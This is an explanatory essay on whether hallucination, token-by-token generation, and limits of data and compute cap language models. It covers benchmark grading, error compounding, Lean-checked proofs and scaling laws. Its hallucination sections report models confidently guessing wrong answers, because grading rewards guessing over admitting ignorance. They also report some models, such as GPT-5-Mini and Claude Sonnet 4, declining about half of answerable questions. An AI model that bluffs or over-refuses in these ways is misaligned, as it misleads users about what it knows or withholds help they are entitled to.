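Kalai and colleagues blame the way benchmarks grade answers for the fact that chatbots still guess. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday therefore earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than admitting ignorance earns. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade this way. The tenth gives partial credit for admitting uncertainty, though possibly less than for a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

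"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a model should answer only when it is more than t confident, a wrong answer should lose t/(1 − t) points. For t = 90%, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would then lose a point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), so it should decline. At 95%, it would gain half a point. The paper recommends that established benchmarks adopt this rule, because a few special tests of hallucination can't outweigh many tests that reward guessing.

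The arithmetic is hard to dispute. But the survey of benchmarks isn't an experiment, so it doesn't show how much less models would hallucinate if the grading changed.

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that abstention can improve. The study gave ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights answerable and unanswerable questions, and compared the score of the most likely first word of an answer with that of the most likely first word of a refusal. The difference between the two scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions much better than chance, so the models contained information about which questions they couldn't answer. Even so, they leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

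The researchers traced the decision to a small part of each network, typically about 5% of its components. Components in earlier layers made the model more likely to answer, and those in later layers made it less likely, but often not by enough. A small classifier that read the activity of these components made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did by default. It also wrongly declined 2.5 times less often, so the improvement didn't come from declining more often overall.

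*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) presents another impossibility theorem. It shows that under certain conditions a model's combined answer is more confident than its components justify, but Karpowicz says that this doesn't prove the answer wrong.

### Valid output and varied output

A different line of theory began with Kleinberg and Mullainathan's 2024 theorem about learners that see only correct examples. In the theorem, a "language" is an infinite set of valid strings, and any string outside it is a hallucination. An opponent secretly picks one language from a collection that the learner knows, then reveals its strings one by one so that every string eventually appears. After each example, the learner must produce a string that the opponent hasn't yet revealed. For any countable collection, meaning one whose languages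 can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, some method hallucinates only finitely many times.

This was surprising because classical results by Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown that learners can't identify the language itself in most such collections. A learner can produce valid strings without knowing exactly which strings are valid.

Suppose all even numbers are valid. The odd numbers may all be valid too, or only those up to some limit, and the learner doesn't know which. A learner that produces only even numbers is never wrong, but if there is no limit, it misses half the valid numbers.

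A more ambitious learner would aim to reach a point where it could produce every remaining valid number and no invalid ones. The opponent can prevent this:

1. The opponent reveals the odd numbers up to 7, then only even numbers. The limit might really be 7, so the learner must eventually settle on 7.
2. The opponent then reveals 9, and again only even numbers until the learner settles on 9.
3. The opponent continues in the same way with 11, 13 and so on. Every odd number appears in the end, so there was never a limit, but the learner has settled on a wrong one infinitely often.

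Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that this conflict is common, even when the examples are drawn at random rather than chosen by an opponent. For most collections of languages, every learner in a large class that includes next-token predictors either produces invalid strings or leaves out valid ones.

The conflict disappears if the learner also sees examples of invalid strings. In the example above, learning that 9 is invalid would reveal the limit. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that with such negative examples, a learner can achieve both validity and breadth for every countable collection. They suggest that the feedback models receive after pre-training could provide these examples. Their impossibility result, like the birthday bound, therefore mainly concerns pre-training, and developers continue training models after that stage.

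Even without negative examples, the trade-off is milder than it first appeared. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, report a result by Kleinberg and Wei that uses a less demanding measure of breadth, the share of the language the learner produces over time. For every countable collection of languages, some method makes only finitely many mistakes and still produces at least half of the language. No method can guarantee more, because the opponent may reveal the other half first, and the learner can't repeat those strings.

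Panigrahi and colleagues then study learners that may keep making mistakes forever at a limited rate. For every rate above zero, they construct a collection that a learner can handle at that rate but not at any lower one. They also construct one for which an opponent can stop any learner from ever producing a valid string. All these collections are uncountable. There are only countably many computer programs, so if a program could in principle check which strings of ordinary language are valid, the original positive theorem applies instead.

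### Error rates of current models

A model's measured error rate depends on how many facts it has learned and how often it guesses when it lacks the answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark of factual questions whose score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for refusals. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, including those it refused, so a model that gets most questions right can still have a high rate.

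The table converts the published figures into approximate shares of all questions. The result for Claude Fable 5.1 comes from *All evaluations*, a results page from Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the benchmark. The company has updated the test since 2025, so comparisons between years are rough.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 39% | 39% | 22% |
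| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 22% | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 68% | 22% | 10% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers equally often, but Fable gave about four times as many right ones, so error rate alone is a poor measure of quality. Fable still guessed on most of the questions it couldn't answer. It made fewer errors than GPT-5 because it knew more, and it could make fewer still by declining more often.

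When the benchmark came out in November 2025, only three models scored above zero. The best score in the latest results is 54, for Gemini 4 Carbon. No model got more than 68% of the questions right, so Gemini got at most about 14% wrong. In earlier 2026 results, Artificial Analysis listed a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. As the theory predicts, a model can achieve a rate that low by declining to answer nearly every question, though that makes it of little use.

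Other tests show the same trade-off. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both answered 38.8% of the questions acceptably. Llama hallucinated on 30% and declined most of the rest, while Gemma hallucinated on nearly 59% and almost never declined. Some larger models were too cautious, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which each declined about half the questions.

*PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about concepts that don't exist. On average, they made something up 33.4% of the time when asked what the concept meant, but 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. They could often recognise an invented concept but didn't always use that ability. The overall rate ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. Models that declined to answer more often on invented concepts also tended to decline more often on real ones.

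We can't use these figures to test the birthday bound directly, because the makers of commercial models don't disclose how often each answer appears in the training data. But models with the same knowledge can have very different error rates, so much of the error in current models comes from how they handle uncertainty rather than from a statistical minimum.

Artificial Analysis tests what models can recall without search, so its results don't describe a chatbot that looks things up. Search should help most with the facts behind the birthday bound, because a date that appears on a single web page is hard to memorise but may be easy to find. Kalai and Vempala make a similar case for letting models consult a database, even one built entirely from their own training data. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations, but add that ordinary grading still rewards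 a guess when the search finds nothing. Published comparisons of the same 2026 model with and without search are hard to find, so the size of the reduction in current systems is unclear.

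## Does generating one token at a time limit how long or how original an output can be?

Generating one token at a time sets no fixed limit on the length or originality of an output, despite two well-known arguments that it does. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that small errors accumulate until a long answer is almost certain to be wrong. His formula for this is correct if nothing can repair an error, but by 2026 AI agents were writing proofs millions of lines long, with software to find their mistakes. David Cropley, who studies creativity, argues that word probabilities hold language models to an amateur level. That limit follows from how he measures effectiveness, and it doesn't carry over from single words to whole works.

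### LeCun's formula

Imagine all the correct answers to a question as a tree in which each branch is a possible next token. If every token has a probability e of leaving the tree, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If e is 0.01, that is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. LeCun has made this argument since 2023. In posts collected on a Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he wrote that training can make e smaller but can't eliminate the problem. He proposed a model that is equally fluent but doesn't generate token by token.

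The formula assumes that every token is equally likely to be wrong, that one error doesn't change the chance of another, and that errors are permanent. LeCun has been open about the second assumption. His slides for a seminar at New York University include the words "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. He also called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

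### Uneven and connected errors

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide tokens into two groups. Key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, depend on distant context or general knowledge. Grammar and the preceding text largely determine the rest. With k key tokens, their formula is

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

Uneven error rates alone don't make a long answer more likely to be flawless. Suppose 90 of 1,000 tokens are key tokens with an error rate of 11%, and the others have a rate of 0.01%. The average is still about 1%, and the chance of a flawless answer is about 0.003%, slightly lower than if every token had a 1% error rate. The chance improves only if the number of key tokens, k, grows more slowly than the answer's length, n. If k eventually stops growing and the other tokens become almost error-free, extra length barely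 reduces the chance of a flawless answer.

Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that k grows slowly, because even a book-length argument rests on a limited number of decisions. Their main evidence doesn't support this. They cite a measurement in which about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depended on distant context, but if that share is constant, k grows in proportion to n. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates on the same benchmark.

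*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) also argues that reliability depends on the number of hard parts in a task, not the number of tokens. It revisits the multiplication test from *Faith and Fate*, in which GPT-4 solved 59% of three-digit problems but only 4% of four-digit ones. Multiplying two three-digit numbers by hand takes nine single-digit multiplications, and multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16. If a fixed error rate per single-digit multiplication explained the 59%, accuracy on the four-digit problems should have been about 39%, far above the actual 4%.

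*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern on repetitive tasks with a single right answer. Accuracy was almost perfect for short sequences but collapsed faster than exponentially as they got longer, because earlier steps affected the error rate of later ones. LeCun's critics are therefore right that errors aren't independent, but this dependence can reduce the reliability of long outputs as well as improve it.

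### Errors that can be repaired

The most important assumption is that errors are permanent. A chain of thought containing "17 × 3 = 41, no, 51" has a mistake but still reaches the right answer. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions whether it describes systems in which a verifier guides the model.

If a model can recover from errors, its chance of being on the right track doesn't have to keep falling as the text gets longer. Suppose a model on the right track has a 1% chance of going wrong at each token, and a model that has gone wrong has a 10% chance of getting back at each token. The chance of being on the right track then settles at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%.

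A less forgiving case is one where software catches and fixes 99.9% of errors immediately, and the rest are permanent. That reduces e from 0.01 to 0.00001:

| Tokens | Chance of a correct answer, nothing fixed | With 99.9% of errors fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 99% |
| 100,000 | practically zero | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | practically zero | 0.005% |

The second column also reaches 37%, but at a length a thousand times greater. LeCun is right that any fixed rate of permanent errors ruins a long enough text.

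Catching 99.9% of errors is also hard if the checker is another language model. The mathematician Najib Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes giving promising arguments to two or three other models and asking them what is wrong. Their objections often save time, but Idrissi doesn't treat their agreement as conclusive, because their errors aren't independent. If three checkers each miss 10% of errors independently, all three miss only 0.1%, which gives the 99% chance in the table for 1,000 tokens. If they all miss the same 10%, the chance falls to 37%.

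In a later debate with the physicist Adam Brown, reported by The Decoder, LeCun called language models useful tools with superhuman knowledge in text form, but still argued that predicting tokens is the wrong basis for understanding physical reality. The error formula can't show whether this broader claim is true.

### A proof of 13 million lines

The proof assistant Lean checks mathematical proofs much more strictly than a language model does. Its kernel, a small program, checks that each step follows from the axioms. In August 2026, AI agents used Lean to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, dozens of agents worked for 11 days and produced about six billion tokens. The proof has 13 million lines.

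At a guess of ten tokens per line, the proof contains 130 million tokens. If agents had made an error in 1% of them and fixed 99.9% of those errors, about 1,300 would have remained. Lean makes such a long proof possible because it rejects faulty proofs and the agents can try again. The final version uses 29,511 theorems, whose proofs Lean can check separately. If each attempt at a theorem had a 10% chance of success, the chance of getting them all right on the first try, without a checker, would be 1 in 10^29511. With a checker, the agents would need ten attempts per theorem on average, or about 295,000 in total, and the effort would grow in proportion to the length of the proof.

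The agents did make mistakes. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, describes an agent that approved a false lemma on the last day. Another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about. Lean would never have accepted a proof of the lemma, but without the second review the agents could have wasted time looking for one. The timeline also includes a 7,300-line proof that Lean accepted on the first submission. That would have been practically impossible if every hundredth token had contained a permanent error, though the agent may have tested parts of the proof before submitting it.

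Checking each step wasn't enough. Several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. The successful run used a platform, Prove2Me, that kept a shared map of the theorems and showed which ones were ready to prove. No model had to keep track of the whole proof or write it in one continuous output, so the result is weak evidence of how long a single model can write without help.

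Later models needed less structure. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a November experiment in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher's guidance. They used a third as many tokens, and their proof was a seventh as long. But they started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the earlier project.

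Lean can't check whether a theorem stated in code is the one mathematicians had in mind. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a separate program confirmed that the statement matched the one in Lean's main mathematical library. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to formalise the theorem, writes in *FLT* (2026), on his blog Xena, that he also compiled the code and ran that check. Lean has had bugs in the past and could still contain one. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, because two versions are unlikely to share a bug.

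### Human proofs contain errors too

The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its proof runs to about 10,000 to 15,000 pages in hundreds of journal articles by more than 100 people, according to Scientific American. If each of 15,000 pages had an independent 1% chance of containing an error, the chance of a proof with no errors would be less than 1 in 10^65.

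The published proof did contain errors, most of them minor. They came to light during work on a computer-checked version, which the company Axiom Math announced in October 2026. Dozens of AI agents wrote that version in 24 days under the direction of the company's staff. The theorem survived because mathematicians' errors, like those of the agents, can usually be repaired. The formula (1 − e)^n gives the chance that a text contains no errors, which is a much stricter requirement than reaching a correct conclusion.

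For Fermat, the checker helped agents translate a proof that mathematicians already trusted, and for the classification it also improved the human record. Axiom has since formalised the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry. Its agents turned about 7,654 pages into some 16 million lines of checked code, according to Mehta in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. Such lengths are far harder to reach in a field without a checker, such as fiction, where no program reports an error if a novel contradicts itself in chapter 30.

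### A ceiling of 0.25 on creativity

Cropley, a professor at the University of South Australia, published his argument in November 2025. He treats creativity as effectiveness multiplied by novelty, both on a scale from 0 to 1. In a language model, a word's effectiveness is its probability p, since a likely word fits its context, and its novelty is 1 − p. The product is largest when p is one half:

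creativity = p(1 − p) ≤ 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

ScienceBlog's *Why Machines Can’t Match Our Wildest Ideas* places language models at the threshold between amateur and professional. The University of South Australia (2025) concluded that they will "never rival the originality or ingenuity of the most creative individuals".

The arithmetic is right, but the definition produces strange results. After "So long and thanks for", a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "that" a probability of 0.08. The formula scores "all" at 0.25 and "that" at 0.07, so it rates the more predictable word as more creative. A program that prints random 0s and 1s would get the maximum score for every digit.

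The 0.25 cap would also apply to people's words, including a novelist's, if they were measured the same way. To place professionals above the models, Cropley has to judge human effectiveness by something other than probability, such as readers' opinions. But readers can judge a model's words too, and may find an unlikely word effective.

### From single words to whole works

The formula makes even less sense for a complete text. If a poem has 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, the probability of the whole poem is 0.5^100, or about 8 × 10^−31. Its novelty is then almost exactly 1 and its effectiveness almost 0, so their product is also almost 0. Every long work would score near zero, whether a person or a program wrote it.

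Averaging the scores of individual tokens doesn't work either, because it ignores how the tokens combine. If every token in a 1,000-token argument has a probability of 0.99, each one scores only 0.01 for creativity. But the probability of that exact argument is 0.99^1000, the same 0.004% as in LeCun's example, so a model would write it about once in 23,000 attempts. An argument can therefore be unusual, and perhaps new, even if each word was easy to predict from the ones before.

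A model can also produce many drafts. If one draft in a thousand is both original and good, 1,000 independent drafts have a 63% chance of including at least one, and 5,000 have a 99% chance. A person or program still has to identify the good draft. The proof checker Lean can do this for a proof, provided the theorem is worth proving, but no comparable program can pick the best of 5,000 short stories. That makes judging drafts a more plausible bottleneck for originality than token probabilities.

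Experiments on creativity give mixed results. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study challenges belief that AI can't handle creative tasks* describes a study that compared models with people on 13 tasks, from social and scientific problems to writing stories and adverts. Earlier studies mostly used one task and a model's individual answers. This study also pooled several answers from the same model, and found that the model could then compete with a small group of people.

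University of Essex's *Study shows AI creativity may have peaked* (2025) reports that models had not become more creative over the previous two years, and that GPT-4 had got worse. The researchers concluded that models often produce moderately new ideas but rarely radical ones, and that they tend to combine existing concepts instead of inventing new ones. This is a real weakness in models from 2025 and earlier, but a lack of measured improvement doesn't prove that there is a mathematical limit.

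### Original ideas in mathematics

Mathematics is a harder test of originality, because experts can often tell whether an idea is new. In February 2026 the Fields medallist Martin Hairer said he hadn't seen a plausible example of a language model producing "a genuinely new idea and/or concept", according to *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (The Indian Express, 2026).

A possible example came in May. The Decoder's *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered "PhD-level" math research* reports that Timothy Gowers gave the model open problems about constructing sets of whole numbers with certain properties. On the first, the model took 17 minutes to improve an exponential bound to a quadratic one, which is the best possible. It replaced part of an existing proof with a more efficient tool that was well known in combinatorics, though its use here wasn't obvious. This is the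 kind of recombination that the Essex researchers described.

The second problem was a generalisation for which Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had already proved an exponential bound. He considered the model's first improvement to be routine. The second improvement reduced the bound from exponential to polynomial by fitting certain algebraic structures into a much smaller range of numbers. Rajagopal said he would have been proud to find the idea after a week or two, and that as far as he could tell it was "completely original". Gowers compared the result to a reasonable chapter of a doctoral thesis, and noted that it relied heavily on Rajagopal's ideas.

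By August, AI had settled much more famous problems, almost all of them with counterexamples. Gowers considered whether models are especially good at finding these. He pointed out that they can also prove difficult statements, and that "counterexample" is surprisingly hard to define. The obvious definition is an object that lacks a property all objects of its kind were supposed to have. But Ivan Vinogradov proved that every odd number above some limit N is a sum of three primes. Such an N refutes the opposite claim, that for every N some larger odd number is not such a sum, so by this definition Vinogradov found a counterexample.

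No mathematician would describe the theorem that way. The hard part was showing that every odd number larger than N is the sum of three primes, and N was an afterthought. Gowers therefore suggests asking which object in a statement the mathematician really has to think about. He adds that anyone who believes in a special talent for counterexamples should also explain where that talent comes from.

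One possible explanation is that a model can propose many candidates and discard those that fail, which works well when a candidate is easy to check. This can't be the full explanation, since Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November.

Long proofs also don't have to be very original. Buzzard writes that the formalised proof of Fermat's Last Theorem follows the early literature and adds essentially nothing mathematically. In October an OpenAI model proved the first part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks for a rigorous foundation for equations that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The proof runs to 1,147 pages, with about a million lines of Lean, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. It builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten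 told Mint that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. The second part, called the mass gap, would test originality better, since Witten believes it has no such groundwork. He guesses that a solution is still far off but admits that he could be wrong.

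## Will data, computing power or money run out?

Public human text may run short within a few years, and each further gain from training bigger models on more text costs more than the last. Progress needn't stop soon, though, because developers also improve their data, find ways to get the same result with less compute, train models on tasks that a program can check, and let models compute for longer before they answer. Training on generated data ruins models only when they get too little information from other sources.

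### Two fitted scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted three separate power laws to the loss of language models. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* gives an exponent of 0.076 for the number of weights, 0.095 for the number of training tokens and 0.050 for compute. Doubling the number of weights therefore multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. None of the formulas includes a minimum loss. The paper also implied that developers should use most of any extra compute to make models larger. With ten times the compute, they should make a model 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text.

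Two years later, researchers at DeepMind fitted a different formula:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the floor, A/N^α is the size term for a model with N weights, and B/D^β is the data term for D training tokens. This fit implied that size and text should grow equally, so ten times the compute should go into a model about 3.2 times larger, trained on 3.2 times as much text. To test this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about as much compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the weights and far more text. With constants that Epoch AI re-estimated in 2024, the formula gives:

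| Model | Weights | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

Gopher was short of text, so its extra weights were largely wasted.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the disagreement to how the OpenAI team counted a model's weights. The team had left out embedding weights, the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers. These tables make up a large part of a small model, and the team's largest model had only 1.5 billion weights. When Pearce and Song applied the Chinchilla formula to models of the same sizes and left out the same weights, they got nearly the same advice as OpenAI had given.

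The Chinchilla fit needed corrections too. Epoch AI's re-estimate raised the floor E from 1.693 to 1.817 and the data exponent β from 0.285 to 0.366. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered 115 data points from the published graph and refitted them. It confirmed that model size and training text should grow about equally, but the uncertainty was more than forty times wider than DeepMind had reported.

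The formula also implies that growing only one input can reduce the loss only so far. A model with a billion weights has a size term of about 0.36, so its loss can't fall below about 2.17 even with unlimited text. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) makes the general point that a small model can never reach some of the losses a larger one reaches, however much data it gets. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* derives a stricter version in which only the larger of the two terms counts, so expanding one input far beyond the other brings no benefit.

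### Why the exponent matters

If a developer always divides compute between size and text in the best way, the two removable terms shrink together as compute grows. Their combined exponent is αβ/(α + β), which is 0.155 with DeepMind's constants and 0.178 with Epoch AI's. Small differences in this number have a huge effect on the cost of halving the removable loss:

| Exponent | Compute needed to halve the removable loss |
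|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,050,000 times as much |
| 0.10 | 1,024 times |
| 0.15 | 102 times |
| 0.178 | 49 times |

The low exponent of 0.05 comes largely from leaving out the floor. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), nearly all studies that fit no floor get an exponent of about 0.05. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted the losses of six Pythia models with and without a floor. Omitting the floor changed the exponent for model size by nearly a factor of two and made the average squared error of the fit almost ten times larger.

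How much more loss can be removed depends on the floor, which nobody can measure directly. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) estimated a floor of 0.593 bits per byte of text by extrapolating from public models in one test setting. The best public model it measured, Kimi-K2-Base, scored 0.638, so if the estimate is right, only about 7% of its loss was removable in that setting. The models were given only 512 bytes of context, though, and more context makes text easier to predict, so the floor for long documents should be lower.

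A loss curve that flattens hasn't necessarily reached its floor. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) suggests ways to tell whether it has. If longer training restores the earlier rate of improvement, the obstacle was temporary. If a different design does better on the same data, the old design caused the flattening. A true floor becomes likely only when several good designs converge on the same value over a long enough range.

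### Small falls in loss can be valuable

A model may have little removable loss left and still have a lot to learn, because loss is an average over all tokens and most tokens are easy. Suppose one token in a thousand is the decisive step of a calculation, and a better model raises the probability of the correct token from 10% to 90%. The loss on that token falls by 2.2, but the average loss falls by only 0.0022. The loss curve would hardly change, even though the model would now usually get that step right.

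The predicted losses of two real models, Gopher and Chinchilla, differ by about 0.03, or just over 1%. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%, so Chinchilla gave about a fifth fewer wrong answers.

Falling loss is a good sign that training is working, but it doesn't reliably predict what the model will be able to do. A model can reduce its loss by learning to predict website menus or spelling mistakes, which doesn't make it more useful.

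### "The wall confronting large language models"

The best-known argument from small exponents, in *The wall confronting large language models* (Coveney and Succi, 2025), treats loss as an error like that of a Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a quantity by averaging many random samples. The error of a Monte Carlo simulation has an exponent of 0.5, so making it ten times smaller takes 100 times the resources, which scientists already consider slow. The same improvement takes 10^10 times the resources at an exponent of 0.1, and 10^20 times at 0.05. Coveney and Succi conclude that scaling can't make language models reliable enough for science at any reasonable cost.

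They describe scaling as "wall-free, for now" and don't predict that larger models will get worse, but they claim that the cost will become unsustainable first. They also suggest that the exponents are so small because networks turn well-behaved inputs into outputs with many extreme values, and averages over extreme values settle slowly. This explanation is plausible, but they don't derive the size of the exponents from it.

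Coveney and Succi concede that loss isn't really an error. A slightly wrong prediction of the next word often does no harm, especially in intermediate reasoning that the model can revise. They also leave out reasoning models and agents. This is a major omission, because a proof checker can make a system's final answers far more reliable without reducing its loss.

Another objection is that the exponents of 0.05 to 0.1 ignore the floor. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) reply in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* that including it doesn't help. Suppose the removable loss falls with an exponent of 1/3, and the floor is a tenth of the starting loss. Once resources have grown more than 729-fold, the floor is larger than the removable loss. From then on, the total loss falls ever more slowly, as if the exponent were small.

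The arithmetic is right, but total loss is the wrong measure. The best possible program for predicting fair coin tosses gives each side a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69. More resources can't reduce that loss, so the program's exponent for total loss is zero. By this measure, every model seems to make poorer use of extra resources as it approaches the best possible predictor. The relevant figure is how many resources it takes to remove the part of the loss that can be removed.

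Succi and colleagues also cite a theory that does concern that part. It predicts an exponent of at least about 4/d, where d is the number of independent ways in which the data varies. They put d at around 100 for language models, which gives 0.04. But this is a lower bound, and the measured exponents are much higher, at roughly 0.35 for both model size and data in Epoch AI's version of the Chinchilla fit. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicted data exponents from the statistics of the text. For two small text collections, it predicted exponents between about 0.12 and 0.20, close to those it measured in trained models.

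Part of the argument still holds. Even with an exponent of 0.178, making the removable loss ten times smaller would take about 400,000 times the compute. Nobody can achieve that soon just by building larger versions of the same model.

### How much text is left?

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the stock of public human text amounted to about 300 trillion training tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate allows for poor-quality text and for training on the same text several times. Epoch AI expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032. Alibaba had trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens by 2025, about an eighth of the central estimate.

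Chinchilla used 20 training tokens per weight. At that ratio, 300 trillion tokens would be enough for a model with 15 trillion weights, which would take about 2.7 × 10^28 operations to train. That is more than a thousand times Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. The data term in the fitted formula would fall to about 0.011, a seventh of its value for Chinchilla, so training on all the available text would eliminate most of the removable loss that comes from a shortage of text. This estimate extends the formula far beyond the models it was fitted to. The formula also applies to ordinary web text, and a thousand times more of that text might still contain very little about a rare disease.

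Many developers use far more than 20 tokens per weight, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. They will run out of text sooner than this calculation suggests. Private documents, messages and specialised records could add to the supply, though privacy and copyright restrict their use.

Pictures are less scarce than text. Epoch AI estimated that the images on the web are equivalent to roughly another 300 trillion tokens, and video to more than 1,000 trillion. Image generators have been limited more by a lack of good descriptions than by a lack of pictures, since web captions are often vague or wrong. OpenAI largely avoided this problem with DALL·E 3 in 2023 by having a model write detailed captions for real pictures. These made up 95% of the captions in the final training mix.

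### Chips, power and money

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which Epoch AI published in August 2024, estimated the largest training run that each physical constraint would allow by the end of the decade:

| Constraint | Largest run possible by 2030 (operations) |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10^29 |
| Chip production | 9 × 10^29 |
| Data, including images and video | 2 × 10^30 |
| Delays in moving data between chips | 3 × 10^31 |

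These are central estimates with very wide ranges. Power is the tightest limit because a data centre needs a grid connection and a source of electricity, and both can take years to build. Developers can ease this limit by spreading a training run over several sites.

Even the power limit allows a training run with 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's. If the exponent of 0.178 held at that scale, such a run would remove about four fifths of the removable loss that GPT-4 had left. With an exponent of 0.05, it would remove only 37%. At Chinchilla's ratio, the run would also need around 800 trillion tokens, more than Epoch AI's central estimate of the available text, so developers would have to use other kinds of data or accept a less efficient run.

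Money is harder to forecast than power because it depends on what customers will pay and what investors expect. Epoch AI found that the cost of the most expensive training runs grew about 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2024. Spending can't keep growing at that rate indefinitely, since it would eventually exceed the whole economy. Growth hadn't stopped by the start of 2026, when Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together planned around $500 billion of capital spending, much of it on data centres. If better models don't bring in enough revenue, investors could stop paying for them long before any physical limit applies.

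### The same ability for less compute

Coveney and Succi's calculation assumes that methods stay the same, but methods improve. Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's newsletter, is that the training compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold each year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. At the tenfold rate, better methods alone would take 1.7 years to match a 49-fold increase in compute, or 5.6 years at the twofold rate.

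Ho puts little trust in the exact number. Published estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and almost all rely on a small set of models whose training compute is often a guess. A simpler comparison, between GPT-3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, gives a lower figure of two- to fivefold a year. The two models used about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scored far higher on MMLU. Developers also tune their models to popular benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is.

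Some of the saving comes from distillation, in which a small model trains on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the larger model BERT with about 3% of the training compute. Distillation doesn't reduce the compute needed to reach a level of performance for the first time, because somebody has to train the larger model. Better methods can make up for a shortage of compute for some time, but not all of the progress would continue if compute stopped growing, because changes such as the switch to the transformer save more at larger scales.

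### Learning from checked attempts

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts, needs tasks with checkable answers rather than text to imitate. The supply of such tasks doesn't depend on how much people have written, although someone has to design good ones.

OpenAI reported in September 2024 that o1, one of the first reasoning models, solved 74% of the problems on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI also found that o1's accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the compute used for reinforcement learning, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the compute by the same factor, as in pre-training.

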